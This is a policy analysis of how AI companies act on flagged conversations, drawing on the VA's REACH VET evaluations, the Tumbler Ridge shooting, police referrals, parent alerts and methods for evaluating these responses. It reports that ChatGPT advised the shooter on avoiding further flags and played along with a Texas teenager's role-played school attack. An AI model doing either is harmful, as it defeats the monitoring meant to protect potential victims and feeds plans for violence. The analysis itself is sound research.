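The US Department of Veterans Affairs has tested whether this kind of review reduces deaths among patients in its large health service. Each month, its REACH VET program, introduced in 2017, uses a model to estimate patients' suicide risk from their medical records and flags the top 0.1% at each facility, about 6,300 people nationally. A coordinator tells each flagged patient's clinician, who reconsiders the treatment and contacts the patient. The clinician might arrange more frequent contact or write a safety plan, which sets out what the patient will do in a crisis.

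Patients tend to enter the top 0.1% after an especially bad period, and many would improve anyway (regression to the mean), so a simple before-and-after comparison would make almost any such program look good. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, accounted for this with a "triple differences" design. They measured how each patient's outcomes changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after. They compared that change with the change among patients just below the threshold, between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%. Then they repeated the comparison for 2014 and 2015, before the program existed, using the scores patients would have had.

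| Change in mental health admissions per patient | Top 0.1% | Just below the threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015, no program | −0.72 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| 2017–2018, with the program | −0.77 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

Admissions fell by 0.77 per flagged patient during the program, but fell by almost as much without it. The estimated effect is the difference between the two values in the last column, or 0.06 fewer admissions per patient. Adjusting for age and sex raises it to 0.08, about a tenth of what the before-and-after comparison would suggest. The figures are rounded.

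| Outcome over six months | Estimated effect of the program | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments per patient | +0.31 | 0.06 to 0.55 |
| Mental health admissions per patient | −0.08 | −0.10 to −0.05 |
| Days with an emergency department visit per patient | −0.03 | −0.06 to −0.01 |
| Share with a recorded suicide attempt | −5 percentage points | −6 to −3 |
| Share who died by suicide | +0.07 percentage points | −0.06 to 0.19 |

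So patients kept more appointments and had fewer recorded crises, but the study found no reduction in deaths. (For deaths, the researchers compared the groups only after the flag, since nobody in the study had died before it.)

The fall in recorded attempts is encouraging but uncertain. It was only 2 percentage points before the adjustment for age and sex, and it is surprising that the adjustment made such a difference when the groups were similar in both. The groups' trends also differed slightly before the flag, even after the triple comparison. McCarthy and colleagues argue that closer attention would lead the health service's staff, who record the attempts, to record more of them, so the true benefit could be larger. But patients might also hide an attempt from a clinician who has started calling. Local records can also miss many cases. McCarthy says in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*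 that reports from the health service's sites identify only about one in three suicides among its patients.

Deaths are a much better external outcome because the researchers took them from national death records. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) extended the analysis to patients flagged up to June 2021 and followed some of them for two years.

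| Time after the flag | Suicides in all groups | Relative risk of suicide with the program | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 566 | 1.18 | 0.83 to 1.69 |
| 12 months | 841 | 1.25 | 0.94 to 1.67 |
| 24 months | 904 | 0.92 | 0.68 to 1.24 |

All three intervals include 1, the value for no effect. The program also had no detectable effect on deaths from all causes. Dent and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicides over a year, so a small benefit remains possible. A large benefit looks unlikely in the first year, since the 12-month interval extends only to a 6% reduction, but the 24-month interval extends to 32%.

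Weak implementation can't easily explain the result. Clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 99% by September 2021. The later study includes many of the patients flagged after the early problems. Dent and colleagues suggest that the program may do less for the people most likely to die, who tend to be older, more often male and more likely to use lethal methods than those who survive an attempt.

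The model also limits how many deaths the clinicians could prevent. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, recalculated its scores for five months of 2018. An average of 179 patients died by suicide each month, and the model had flagged only 3.4 of them, missing 98.1%. If clinicians had saved every flagged patient who died that month, suicides would have fallen by about 2%. The program could prevent more than that over a longer period, because a flagged patient stays at risk after the month ends.

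It did better at predicting attempts. About 5.2% of flagged patients attempted suicide or died by it within 30 days, but 85.5% of all attempts and deaths in that period were among patients it had not flagged.

According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), REACH VET had flagged more than 130,000 veterans by late 2025, when Congress encouraged the VA to keep using predictive models. The VA introduced a new version of the model in June 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes the new version as better at identifying high-risk patients, but the summary gives no results for suicide attempts or deaths.

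The REACH VET evaluation compared patients on both sides of a threshold, used data from before the program and measured an outcome that the program's own staff didn't record. Few evaluations of flagging systems do all three, and AI companies have published nothing similar for their review triggers. But the evaluation tested the model, the review and the outreach together. No group of patients received an automatic response without a clinician's review, so the results don't show how much the review itself added. The conditions were also unusually favorable, because the reviewers were clinicians who could examine patients and change their treatment.

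### A protection, or someone to blame?

One objection to mandatory human review is that it mainly shifts responsibility from the company to the reviewer. The company chooses the classifier, the threshold and the number of staff, then gives a reviewer two minutes to approve a referral to the police. If the police question a harmless person, the company can say that a human made the decision. The reviewer also shares the company's incentive to refer doubtful cases, since missing a dangerous user brings more blame than referring a harmless one.

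The main argument for human review is that severe responses do damage when a flag is wrong. In the running example, a company that automatically reported every flag would send the police 9,999 harmless conversations. One fairly good reviewer would cut that to 500. A company can restore a wrongly closed account, but it can't undo a police visit. The Allegheny workers also showed that people with enough information can correct some of a model's mistakes, even when the rules make this harder.

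Both arguments can be right about different companies. Making a person responsible may improve decisions, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people are less prone to automation bias when they are accountable for their decisions. But that helps only if reviewers have the time and authority to reject a flag.

The value of review also depends on which decisions need a second approval. Allegheny required a supervisor's approval to leave a family alone, which suits a hotline meant to avoid missing abused children. For bans and referrals, a company could instead require a second approval to act. It could also test its reviewers by deliberately recreating the county's software fault. To do this, it would put wrong scores on a few old conversations whose correct handling is known and mix them into the queue. If reviewers approve action on nearly all the harmless conversations with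 high scores, their review does little to protect users.

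## Do reports to police and alerts to parents prevent violence and self-harm?

Closing an account is about the most a company can do on its own. Police can visit the person or take away a gun, and a parent can drive a teenager to a hospital. A referral or an alert might therefore prevent harm that a block or a ban could not, but it can also do more damage if the company is wrong. The public evidence on these responses is mostly individual cases, and in the best documented one, OpenAI decided not to call the police.

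### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to report her to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report her. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and brother at home, then five children and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself.

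O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence that in June the company had not found the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. She also disclosed that the shooter had used a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's checks for returning users had missed. The company discovered it only after the shooter's name became public. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, reported that OpenAI's customer service had encouraged people to open new accounts after a ban.

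Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on the shooter's chat history, reports that she moved to the second account soon after the ban and used it until the attack. She discussed firearms, suicide and mass shootings, and got advice from ChatGPT on how to avoid further flags. By September she was showing the chatbot a weapon part she had made. From what is publicly known, the reviewers in June had violent scenarios to judge, and the strongest grounds for a referral, evidence of preparation, appeared later on an account that OpenAI had not connected to her.

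Nobody can say whether calling the police in June would have saved the eight victims. It would have given the police about eight months to act. They might have found weapons, or they might have met a teenager with violent fantasies but no plan and left. She had a history of psychiatric hospitalizations, so a police report would not have been the first sign of trouble.

In October 2026 the FBI arrested a person in Washington State and accused them of giving the shooter advice and money during the six months before the attack. The accused has pleaded not guilty. If the allegation is true, this help began after the ban, and a police visit in June might have interrupted the planning early. But the two allegedly talked every day on Discord, a messaging service, so nothing OpenAI did to the shooter's ChatGPT account could have stopped their conversations.

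A referral also fails if the authorities don't act on it well. Britain's anti-terrorism program, Prevent, received three referrals about the person who later murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in 2024. The first phase of an ongoing public inquiry found that he "could and should have been" stopped, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*.

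### Where to set the bar for calling the police

The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* reports that in 2025 OpenAI required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" before referring an account to police. The newer criterion still requires a credible and imminent risk, but the user need not have mentioned a target, a means or a time. Reviewers can infer the danger from the rest of the conversation. O'Leary wrote that if OpenAI discovered the June account now, it would refer the account to police.

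This judgment is made in hindsight, and it is harder to tell how many other people the same criterion would send to the police. O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before her letter, so the work probably started before the shooting. If the company had applied the looser criterion to accounts it had recently banned for violence, it might have referred this account in time.

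OpenAI's staff disagreed about the case from the start. About a dozen discussed the account, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. According to Mint, an Indian newspaper relaying a Wall Street Journal report, staff met in the summer of 2025 to review about ten cases and settle when to make a referral. The investigators wanted to refer far more people than the 15 to 30 a year the company was then reporting, while the legal team wanted to give users more privacy. The company argued that reporting too many people could itself cause harm, for example by distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

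The staff also discussed two high-school students. OpenAI had contacted the police about one, in Tennessee, who appeared to be using ChatGPT to plan a school shooting. The other, in Texas, spent hours role-playing an attack on his school. He uploaded pictures of himself holding a gun, a map of the school and photos of cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing, and ChatGPT played along. OpenAI's leaders decided not to call the police, and employees know of no violence he has committed since.

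The Texas teenager had mentioned a gun, a place and possible victims, which is more than anyone has reported from the Tumbler Ridge account in June. A criterion strict enough to exclude the teenager would probably have excluded the Tumbler Ridge shooter as well. It's still unclear whether the company was right about the teenager, because the lack of known violence doesn't show that he was harmless in 2025. A visit that led his family to lock up a gun could have been worthwhile even if he never meant to use it.

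The lawsuits that followed the shooting, including seven by victims' families, push companies toward reporting more. British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026, claiming that the company should have warned the police. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) reports that no court has ever applied such a duty to an AI company. The closest model is California's 1976 *Tarasoff* decision, which requires therapists to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens.

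A therapist sees a limited number of patients and knows them, while a company with hundreds of millions of users knows each one only through text. If courts made AI companies pay for missed attackers but never for false reports, the companies would have the same incentive that led the banks in Takáts's model to report everything.

### From 30 referrals a year to 200 a quarter

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that pace it would make more than 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier figure of 15 to 30 a year. The earlier figure comes from unnamed people and the later one from the company, so the two may not measure exactly the same thing.

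User growth alone can't explain an increase this large. If ChatGPT had twice as many users and each was as likely as before to plan violence, referrals would only have doubled. The looser criterion and better detection of warning signs across long conversations probably account for much of the rest. More users may also have been planning attacks, but the total number of referrals isn't evidence of that.

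Widening the criterion could still have been the right decision. The following example uses invented risks and assumes police stop half of the people who would otherwise have attacked someone.

| | Referred under the old criterion | Added by the new criterion |
|---|---|---|
| People referred each year | 30 | 770 |
| Share who would have attacked someone | 10% | 1% |
| Attacks prevented | 1.5 | 3.9 |
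| People referred per attack prevented | 20 | 200 |

Here the new criterion more than triples the number of attacks prevented, but each additional attack prevented requires reports on 200 people, compared with 20 under the old criterion. Many people would accept that if a report usually led to a short conversation with an officer, but fewer would if it usually led to weeks in jail. If only one in 10,000 of the added people would have attacked someone, the extra reports would prevent one attack every 26 years, or one for about every 20,000 referrals. OpenAI's published total is equally consistent with all of these possibilities.

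Police could probably handle the present volume of two hundred referrals in three months, spread over an unknown number of countries. That is far fewer than the reports OpenAI sends to the child-protection clearinghouse. YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry that police would be "inundated" if the company reported all the hate speech it removed, but that would be a much larger volume. Grossman and colleagues found that police who handle clearinghouse reports are overloaded, and the same could happen with these referrals if many companies adopt loose criteria.

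The referrals already outnumber the emergency requests OpenAI receives from authorities. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a quarter. The two counts cover different periods, but when OpenAI gives authorities information in an emergency, it now seems to be acting mostly on its own suspicion.

Rijo notes that the announcement left out the countries and agencies that received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, and the total for any earlier quarter. To judge whether the referrals help, outsiders would also need to know:

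- how many conversations the classifiers flagged for possible violence, and how many of those the reviewers dismissed
- how many users OpenAI banned for violence without a referral, and how many of them later attacked someone
- how many referrals the police found to be groundless
- what happened to the people referred, including those whom police did not arrest

The figures on banned users who were never referred would be especially useful, because the Tumbler Ridge shooter was one of them.

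OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. It will describe how the company detects and responds to violence, give anonymized examples, and include "relevant data" on how well its safeguards work. OpenAI hasn't committed to specific figures, so the report could include error rates and outcomes, or only more totals.

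### Did the referrals disrupt violent plots?

OpenAI claims that its referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports as support, one about a farmer in Brazil and the other about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. The Florida case is probably that of a former Goldman Sachs analyst. *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, an article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, describes the analyst's case based on a report in the German newspaper Bild.

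Anthropic has made at least one referral that became public. In September 2026, a Florida woman told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Cheon and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, staff reviewed them, and the company contacted the authorities.

| Person | Company's decision | Known cost to the person | Known violence |
|---|---|---|---|
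| Former analyst, Florida case | Referral to the FBI | Eight years' probation, two of them with an electronic tag | None reported |
| Farmer, Brazil | Referral to the FBI, which told Brazil | 54 days in custody, then an electronic tag | None reported |
| Claude user, Florida | Referral to the authorities | Arrest and a criminal charge | None reported |
| Teenager, Texas | No referral | None from the police | None known |

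The last column is the same in every row. No violence occurs whether police disrupted a real plot or there was never a plot, so the outcome of a single case can't show which happened.

The analyst's case is the most persuasive. He told ChatGPT in detail how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, and discussed her habits and the places she liked. She had ended the relationship by phone because she was afraid of how he would react. She might have gone to the police herself, but she presumably didn't know what he was writing. The court took the threats seriously, though his sentence doesn't establish that he would have carried them out. Either way, the court banned him from contacting her and from owning guns, which gives her some protection.

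The evidence is weaker for the Brazilian farmer. Rijo reports that authorities accused him of talking to ChatGPT for two months about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. They released him on August 13 and banned him from approaching his son. If the accusation is correct, his detention may have saved the boy's life. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a lot, because the chatbot helped build the fantasy in the Texas case. This referral was also probably not one of the 200. Fifty-four days before August 13 is June 20, so OpenAI must have contacted the FBI before the third quarter began.

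The woman in Florida says she used Claude as a diary, according to a Cybernews report that Cheon and colleagues cite. Police arrested her on a charge of making written threats. It is unclear whether the law covers such a message, since some threat statutes apply only if another person received the threat or could have seen it. If she meant what she wrote, the officers at the sheriff's office were in danger and the referral may have protected them. If she didn't, she was arrested and charged over something she never meant anyone to read.

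Her arrest also shows why OpenAI could not prove its claim by counting arrests. When the alleged crime consists of words typed to a chatbot, the referral makes the arrest possible. A company that referred more people would see more arrests even if none of those people were dangerous. It would be stronger evidence if police had found preparations outside the conversation, such as a recently bought gun or a trip to the target, though some people who prepare an attack abandon it.

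Critics' evidence has a similar gap. Tech Against Terrorism, a British organization, gave the Southport Inquiry a list of more than 30 cases in which attackers or plotters had used AI, according to HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry*. The attacks killed more than 70 people. The list is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that the attacks depended on AI or that referrals would have stopped them. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told the inquiry that the number of cases involving ChatGPT was unsurprising because so many people use it.

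### What would justify a referral?

Companies have to decide whether to report a conversation or alert a parent before they know which users are dangerous, so they need a standard that doesn't depend on hindsight. Cheon and colleagues propose one based on "contextual integrity", the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that each setting has its own norms for sharing information. On this view, passing a conversation to the police can be wrong even though the company already holds the text, because the user shared it for a different purpose.

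They developed eight criteria from American rules that let doctors, therapists and communications providers break confidentiality to prevent serious harm. A "required" criterion must always hold, but a company may set aside a "presumptive" one under a narrow exception it has published in advance. They then checked 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI against the criteria.

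| Criterion | Strength | What the companies' documents state |
|---|---|---|
| Serious danger to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company requires one |
| Decision by a person, based on facts, with the deciding factors published | Required | Only OpenAI says people decide, and none publishes the deciding factors |
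| Suitable recipient, with police only for danger to others | Recommended | Only OpenAI keeps self-harm cases from the police |
| No more information than necessary | Required | Only Microsoft says it limits the amount |
| Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended | A task for the state, so not assessed |
| Notice of the rules beforehand, and of the referral afterwards | Required beforehand, recommended afterwards | Only OpenAI publishes both its procedure and its general criterion, and none promises notice afterwards |

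OpenAI does best, but its result depends on whether its safety notice or its privacy policy takes priority. The safety notice limits referrals to imminent violence, while the privacy policy also allows OpenAI to share data with governments to protect property and for other reasons. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the safety notice. If the privacy policy comes first, no company limits referrals to threats to life. The ratings in the table also involve some judgment, since the three researchers agreed on 41 of 48 and settled the rest by majority.

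Anthropic's published threshold is much broader than OpenAI's. Anthropic may share information when it believes in good faith that this will prevent serious harm to a person or to property, and it may report a user's messages at its "sole discretion". Its policy doesn't require the danger to be imminent. The Florida messages would probably have met a stricter standard on most points, since they named a target and a weapon. Staff also reviewed them, though Anthropic doesn't promise in its documents that a person will decide, so a company's practice can be stricter or looser than its published policy.

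The narrow exception allows a referral without a named target or date if the conversation reveals concrete preparations and a reviewer confirms that the person intends an attack and could realistically carry it out. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the second account might have met that test. From what is publicly known, the June account might not have, in which case the proposed standard would have led to the same decision OpenAI made. Cheon and colleagues would handle lesser concerns with warnings, account restrictions and advice about counseling, but they accept that suspending the account did not prevent this attack.

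The criterion about sharing no more than necessary protects the user's privacy, but police who see only a short excerpt may mistake fiction for a plan. The Brazilian lawyer complains that investigators saw too little. A company could reduce both the privacy loss and the risk of misreading by sending the full exchange around the threat, including the chatbot's replies, and leaving out unrelated conversations.

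Cheon and colleagues also want a judge to decide separately whether the state can punish a user for the referred conversation itself. Police could still use a referral to prevent an attack, and the ordinary rules would apply to evidence of other crimes. This would make a mistaken referral less damaging to someone who had only written down an angry thought, though it would not prevent the police visit.

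### Would people stop confiding?

Fear of a report could lead some users to stop telling a chatbot about violent or suicidal thoughts. Cheon and colleagues cite the fall in Wikipedia views after the Snowden revelations and a study that found fewer internet searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government. In a separate survey, most respondents said they would be more careful about what they searched for if they knew the government was watching.

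Research on suicide, which is closer to the case of a person confiding in a chatbot, has found that some people hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians because they fear forced treatment. This is a reason to expect that some would also hide them from a chatbot that might call someone, although people may also be franker with a machine than with a doctor.

The usual reply is that a credible threat to someone's life outweighs the user's privacy. The law already accepts this for therapists, whose patients have a much stronger claim to confidentiality than chatbot users do. The reply is hard to reject in a single case where the threat is real. If a mother's former partner tells a chatbot how he will kill her, she would want the police to know, and most people would agree with her.

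But people lose trust because of the whole policy, including the cases where there was no real threat. Suppose 1,000 people a year would tell a chatbot about a real plan to hurt someone, the company would refer 80% of them to police, and police would stop half of those. The policy would prevent 400 attacks a year, or 300 if news of the referrals led a quarter of the 1,000 to keep quiet. Nearly all of them would have to keep quiet before the benefit disappeared.

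Most of the harm would fall on the much larger number of people who have such thoughts and would never act. If a million of them confided in a chatbot and 5% stopped, 50,000 would lose an outlet. How much that matters depends on whether the conversations were helping. A person who calms down after describing his anger would lose something valuable if he stopped. The Texas teenager, whose chatbot joined in for hours, might have been better off if he had felt less free to continue.

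Companies can avoid some of this harm by stating specifically what can lead to a referral. Someone who knows that only a serious threat to another person can lead to a referral has less reason to hide suicidal thoughts than someone who knows only that the company "may share information". But a person planning an attack could use a published criterion to decide what to leave out. Cheon and colleagues would therefore publish the kinds of facts that determine a referral, but not how the detection system works. This seems a reasonable compromise, since anyone planning a murder can already guess that revealing the plan is risky.

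### Alerts to parents

When a user is at risk of suicide or self-harm, a company can alert someone close to them instead of the police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, but it may alert a teenager's parents. It tells them only what they or emergency responders need to protect the teenager, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let adult users choose a trusted contact who could receive such an alert.

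*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended its alerts from self-harm to violence in July 2026, and now tells parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. The company is also working on alerts for temporary suspensions, which it may impose after ending several chats in which a user seems fixated on hurting someone. Such an alert might have mattered in a case like the Texas teenager's, because his parents could have looked for a gun that evening without a police visit.

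An alert can prevent harm only if several things happen in sequence. The example below uses invented numbers and starts with 100 teenagers who are in serious danger and have told ChatGPT about it.

| Step | Share who reach it | Teenagers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| A parent has linked the accounts | 40% | 40 |
| The system and reviewers recognize the danger | 80% | 32 |
| The parent sees the alert in time | 75% | 24 |
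| The parent's response prevents the harm | 25% | 6 |

Perfect detection by the company would raise the number of teenagers the alerts protect from 6 to 7.5, while doubling the number of families who link their accounts would raise it to 12. The families who link accounts may be the ones who already watch over their children, so the teenagers who most need an alert may be the least likely to have a parent who can receive one. OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behavior and other signals to identify teenagers who haven't said how old they are, but TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) warns that age estimation and parents' ability to monitor their children both have limits.

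The last step, the parent's response, is the least certain. Some parents will know what to do, and others will panic, punish the child or take away the phone. A few are the reason for the child's distress. A teenager who fears her parents' reaction can switch to another service, and she may be right that an alert would make things worse at home. A short notice protects her privacy, but a frightened parent who doesn't know what the teenager said may misjudge how urgent the danger is.

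OpenAI has published no figures on how many alerts it sends, how many are mistaken or what happens to the teenagers afterwards. The same figures are missing for school monitoring, which has sent similar warnings for years. For self-harm, alerts to parents are still easier to defend than referrals to police, because a mistake usually leads to an awkward conversation rather than an armed officer at the door. A mistaken alert could have much worse consequences for a teenager with an abusive parent.

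### A trial of automated crisis prompts

The least intrusive response to a flag is to encourage the user to get help without telling anyone else. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) tested this in a randomized trial on Koko, an online mental health service where people post about their problems (*Randomized controlled trial of an online machine learning-driven risk assessment and intervention platform for increasing the use of crisis services*).

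Classifiers identified users whose posts suggested they were in crisis, and the platform offered them a referral to a crisis service. Only about 22% said they were very likely to use it. Many said they just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense. A randomly chosen group also received a short automated exchange designed to overcome such obstacles. A few hours later, people in that group were 23% more likely to say they had used a crisis service.

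If 30 of every 100 people would have used a service anyway, an increase of 23% means about 37 would do so with the prompt. This is a useful gain from an inexpensive message that exposes nobody to the police or an angry parent. The gain also shows that displaying a hotline number leaves a lot of room for improvement, and many chatbot companies do little more than that.

This result is less certain than those of most randomized trials because only about 41% of participants answered the follow-up questions. If people who ignored the prompt were more likely to ignore the follow-up, the true effect could be smaller. The answers were also self-reported, and people who have just read a message urging them to call may be reluctant to admit that they didn't.

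The trial compared two responses to the same flag, so it supports improving what users in crisis see but doesn't show that flagging more of them would help. It also measured calls for help over a few hours, not later suicide attempts or deaths. REACH VET increased the number of appointments patients kept but didn't detectably reduce suicides, so even a reliable increase in the use of crisis services might save fewer lives than expected.

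## Which evaluation designs can tell prevention from wider surveillance?

The Koko researchers could compare two messages fairly because each person received one at random. An AI company could test its classifiers, thresholds and responses in the same way, but it would also have to find out what happened to people after they left the chat.

### Running a classifier silently

A company can first run a new classifier on live conversations without acting on its scores, as Anthropic did in its shadow deployment. Medical researchers call this a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes one for a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants. In development, the model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it gave an infant with a blockage a higher score than an infant without one 90% of the time. On new patients, the AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The patients' ages, the side of the affected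 kidney and the image format had all changed. After the developers corrected for this, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

A silent run gives a company a baseline for how many flags to expect and, if reviewers check them, how many are correct. But it can't measure the effect of responding to flags, because nobody acts on them during the run.

Comparing the silent month with the first live month doesn't solve this. In the running example, the average silent month would have 9 injuries and the average live month 6. But even if the response prevented nothing, about one live month in five would have 6 or fewer injuries by chance.

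Running a tool silently is more useful inside a randomized trial. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that warns clinicians about possible mistakes at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Penda Health, which owns the clinics, randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians and ran it silently for the rest, so the researchers could count the alerts that the second group would have received. Among clinicians who had the tool, the share of visits that set off a serious alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. That fall could mean that the clinicians were learning or that their patients had simpler problems, and the silent alerts in the other group help to separate the two explanations.

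Even in medicine, silent trials vary widely in method and reporting, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that no formal guidance exists for them.

### Holding out a random group

A holdout is a randomly chosen group that doesn't get a feature when other users do. The neighborhood social network Nextdoor used holdouts to test filters for offensive content. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) analyzes two of these trials, with 100,000 members each.

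In the trial that began in November 2023, a classifier scored English-language posts and comments almost as soon as members wrote them. For half of the members, the filter hid anything that scored 0.70 or higher. Those members saw 95% fewer offensive posts than the others. But they visited just as often and read and posted about as much, and the researchers could not detect any reduction in the number of offensive posts or comments they wrote.

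One limit of this result would also matter in a chatbot trial. The filter changed what members saw, not who could see their posts, so authors in both groups lost the same readers. The trial therefore tested whether reducing the offensive content people see also reduces how much of it they write, but not how authors react to losing their audience.

The filter study also had little chance of detecting a moderate change in offensive writing. Grüning and Katsaros calculate that they could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. But members wrote only about two offensive comments per 1,000 people, and 0.02 standard deviations is about half of that average. The filter could have reduced offensive comments by a fifth without the researchers noticing.

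*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several problems that can arise in these trials. People in the control group may use an AI system that the study didn't give them, participants may influence one another, and the developer may update the model halfway through. The paper recommends using a fixed version of the model and randomizing whole groups where people affect each other. Chatbot users don't usually read each other's conversations, so they are unlikely to influence one another that way, but a chatbot company should at least randomize by person. If it randomized by conversation, a user who got a refusal could open a new chat and land in the other group.

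### Randomizing near the threshold

A tie-breaker design lets a company test its response without withholding it from the users who seem most dangerous. The company responds to everyone above an upper threshold and nobody below a lower one, and chooses at random in between. In the running example, the lower threshold adds 20,048 flags, 50 of them dangerous. The company could review a random half of the added flags and keep reviewing all 10,899 original flags.

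The result would apply only to cases in that band, but those are the cases a company needs to know about when deciding whether to lower its threshold.

*Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) places these designs between a full randomized trial and regression discontinuity, which Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used at Facebook's thresholds. With a single sharp threshold, everyone who gets the response has a higher score than everyone who doesn't, so the effect of the response is hard to separate from the effect of being riskier.

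*Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) assumes that outcomes rise or fall with the score along straight lines. If scores are also evenly spread, a sharp threshold needs four times as many people as full randomization to estimate the average effect equally well. Randomizing only people in the middle half of the scores needs about 1.7 times as many as full randomization. *Multivariate Tie-breaker Designs* (2022) explains that widening that range leaves more high-scoring people without the treatment, which is a greater loss if they are the ones who benefit most.

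When nobody should go without a response, a company can choose randomly between two responses, as Koko did. This shows which one works better, but not whether either is better than no response, because two useless responses would look the same as two equally good ones.

### Rolling out in stages

Companies often launch a feature in some countries or products before others. If an alert for parents reaches Canada in January and Australia in July, Australia can serve as the comparison for the first six months:

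effect = change in Canada − change in Australia

Suppose injuries from self-harm fall from 100 to 90 per 100,000 teenagers in Canada and from 80 to 76 in Australia. The estimated effect is 6 fewer injuries per 100,000, because Canada's rate would presumably have fallen by 4 anyway.

That assumption, called parallel trends, is that without the alert, injuries in the two countries would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can check whether injuries in the two countries changed by similar amounts in earlier years. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) recommends that evaluators who can't randomize report at least the earlier trend and any changes in the population. In its example, outcomes were better after a system's launch than before, but worse than if the earlier trend had continued, so the system appeared to have done harm.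 The assumption is likely to fail when a company launches first where a crisis is at its worst, because crises tend to ease on their own.

The launch must also not change how the outcome is recorded. Suppose a referral program cuts violent crimes from 1,000 to 900, but the added attention leads police to record 60% of them instead of 50%. Recorded crimes rise from 500 to 540, so a program that prevented 100 crimes looks harmful. Similarly, an alert could lead parents to take a teenager to hospital for an injury they would otherwise never have seen. Death counts are less likely to be distorted in this way.

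Randomizing within each stage removes the need to assume parallel trends. In an earlier trial, Nextdoor launched a comment filter in five waves between August and October 2022 and randomly divided the members in each wave, so any outside event affected both groups equally. A company could also launch in countries in random order, but with only a dozen countries, one large attack could decide the result.

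Staged comparisons can also show some displacement. Cima, Tessa and colleagues (2024) studied a mass closure of Reddit communities and found that 15.6% of the affected users left Reddit and the rest became 4.1% less toxic overall (*Investigating the heterogeneous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences*). Reddit's data can't show what the users who left wrote elsewhere.

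### Linking a trial to hospital records

A trial in child protection may be the most relevant model for AI companies. Like the workers in Allegheny County, teams in a large Colorado county used a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly assigned households to have their scores shown to the teams or hidden. The trial ran for 17 months and covered 4,681 children, whom the researchers linked to statewide hospital records.

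When workers could see a household's score, its children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams investigated about the same share of reports in both groups, so the improvement didn't come from investigating more families. Grimon and Mills found that workers shifted investigations toward children more likely to come to harm, without simply following the score.

Grimon and Mills kept a household in its original group if someone reported it again. An earlier trial elsewhere had randomized by day and team, so a family with many reports was likely to get the treatment eventually. Grimon and Mills used statewide records because families move. They left out the first 30 days after a report because an investigator may send a child for overdue medical care, which adds hospital visits without any new harm.

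The evidence isn't conclusive. The main measure, an index of six kinds of hospital visit, fell by 0.05 standard deviations with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The researchers had registered the six kinds of visit in advance but not the way they combined them.

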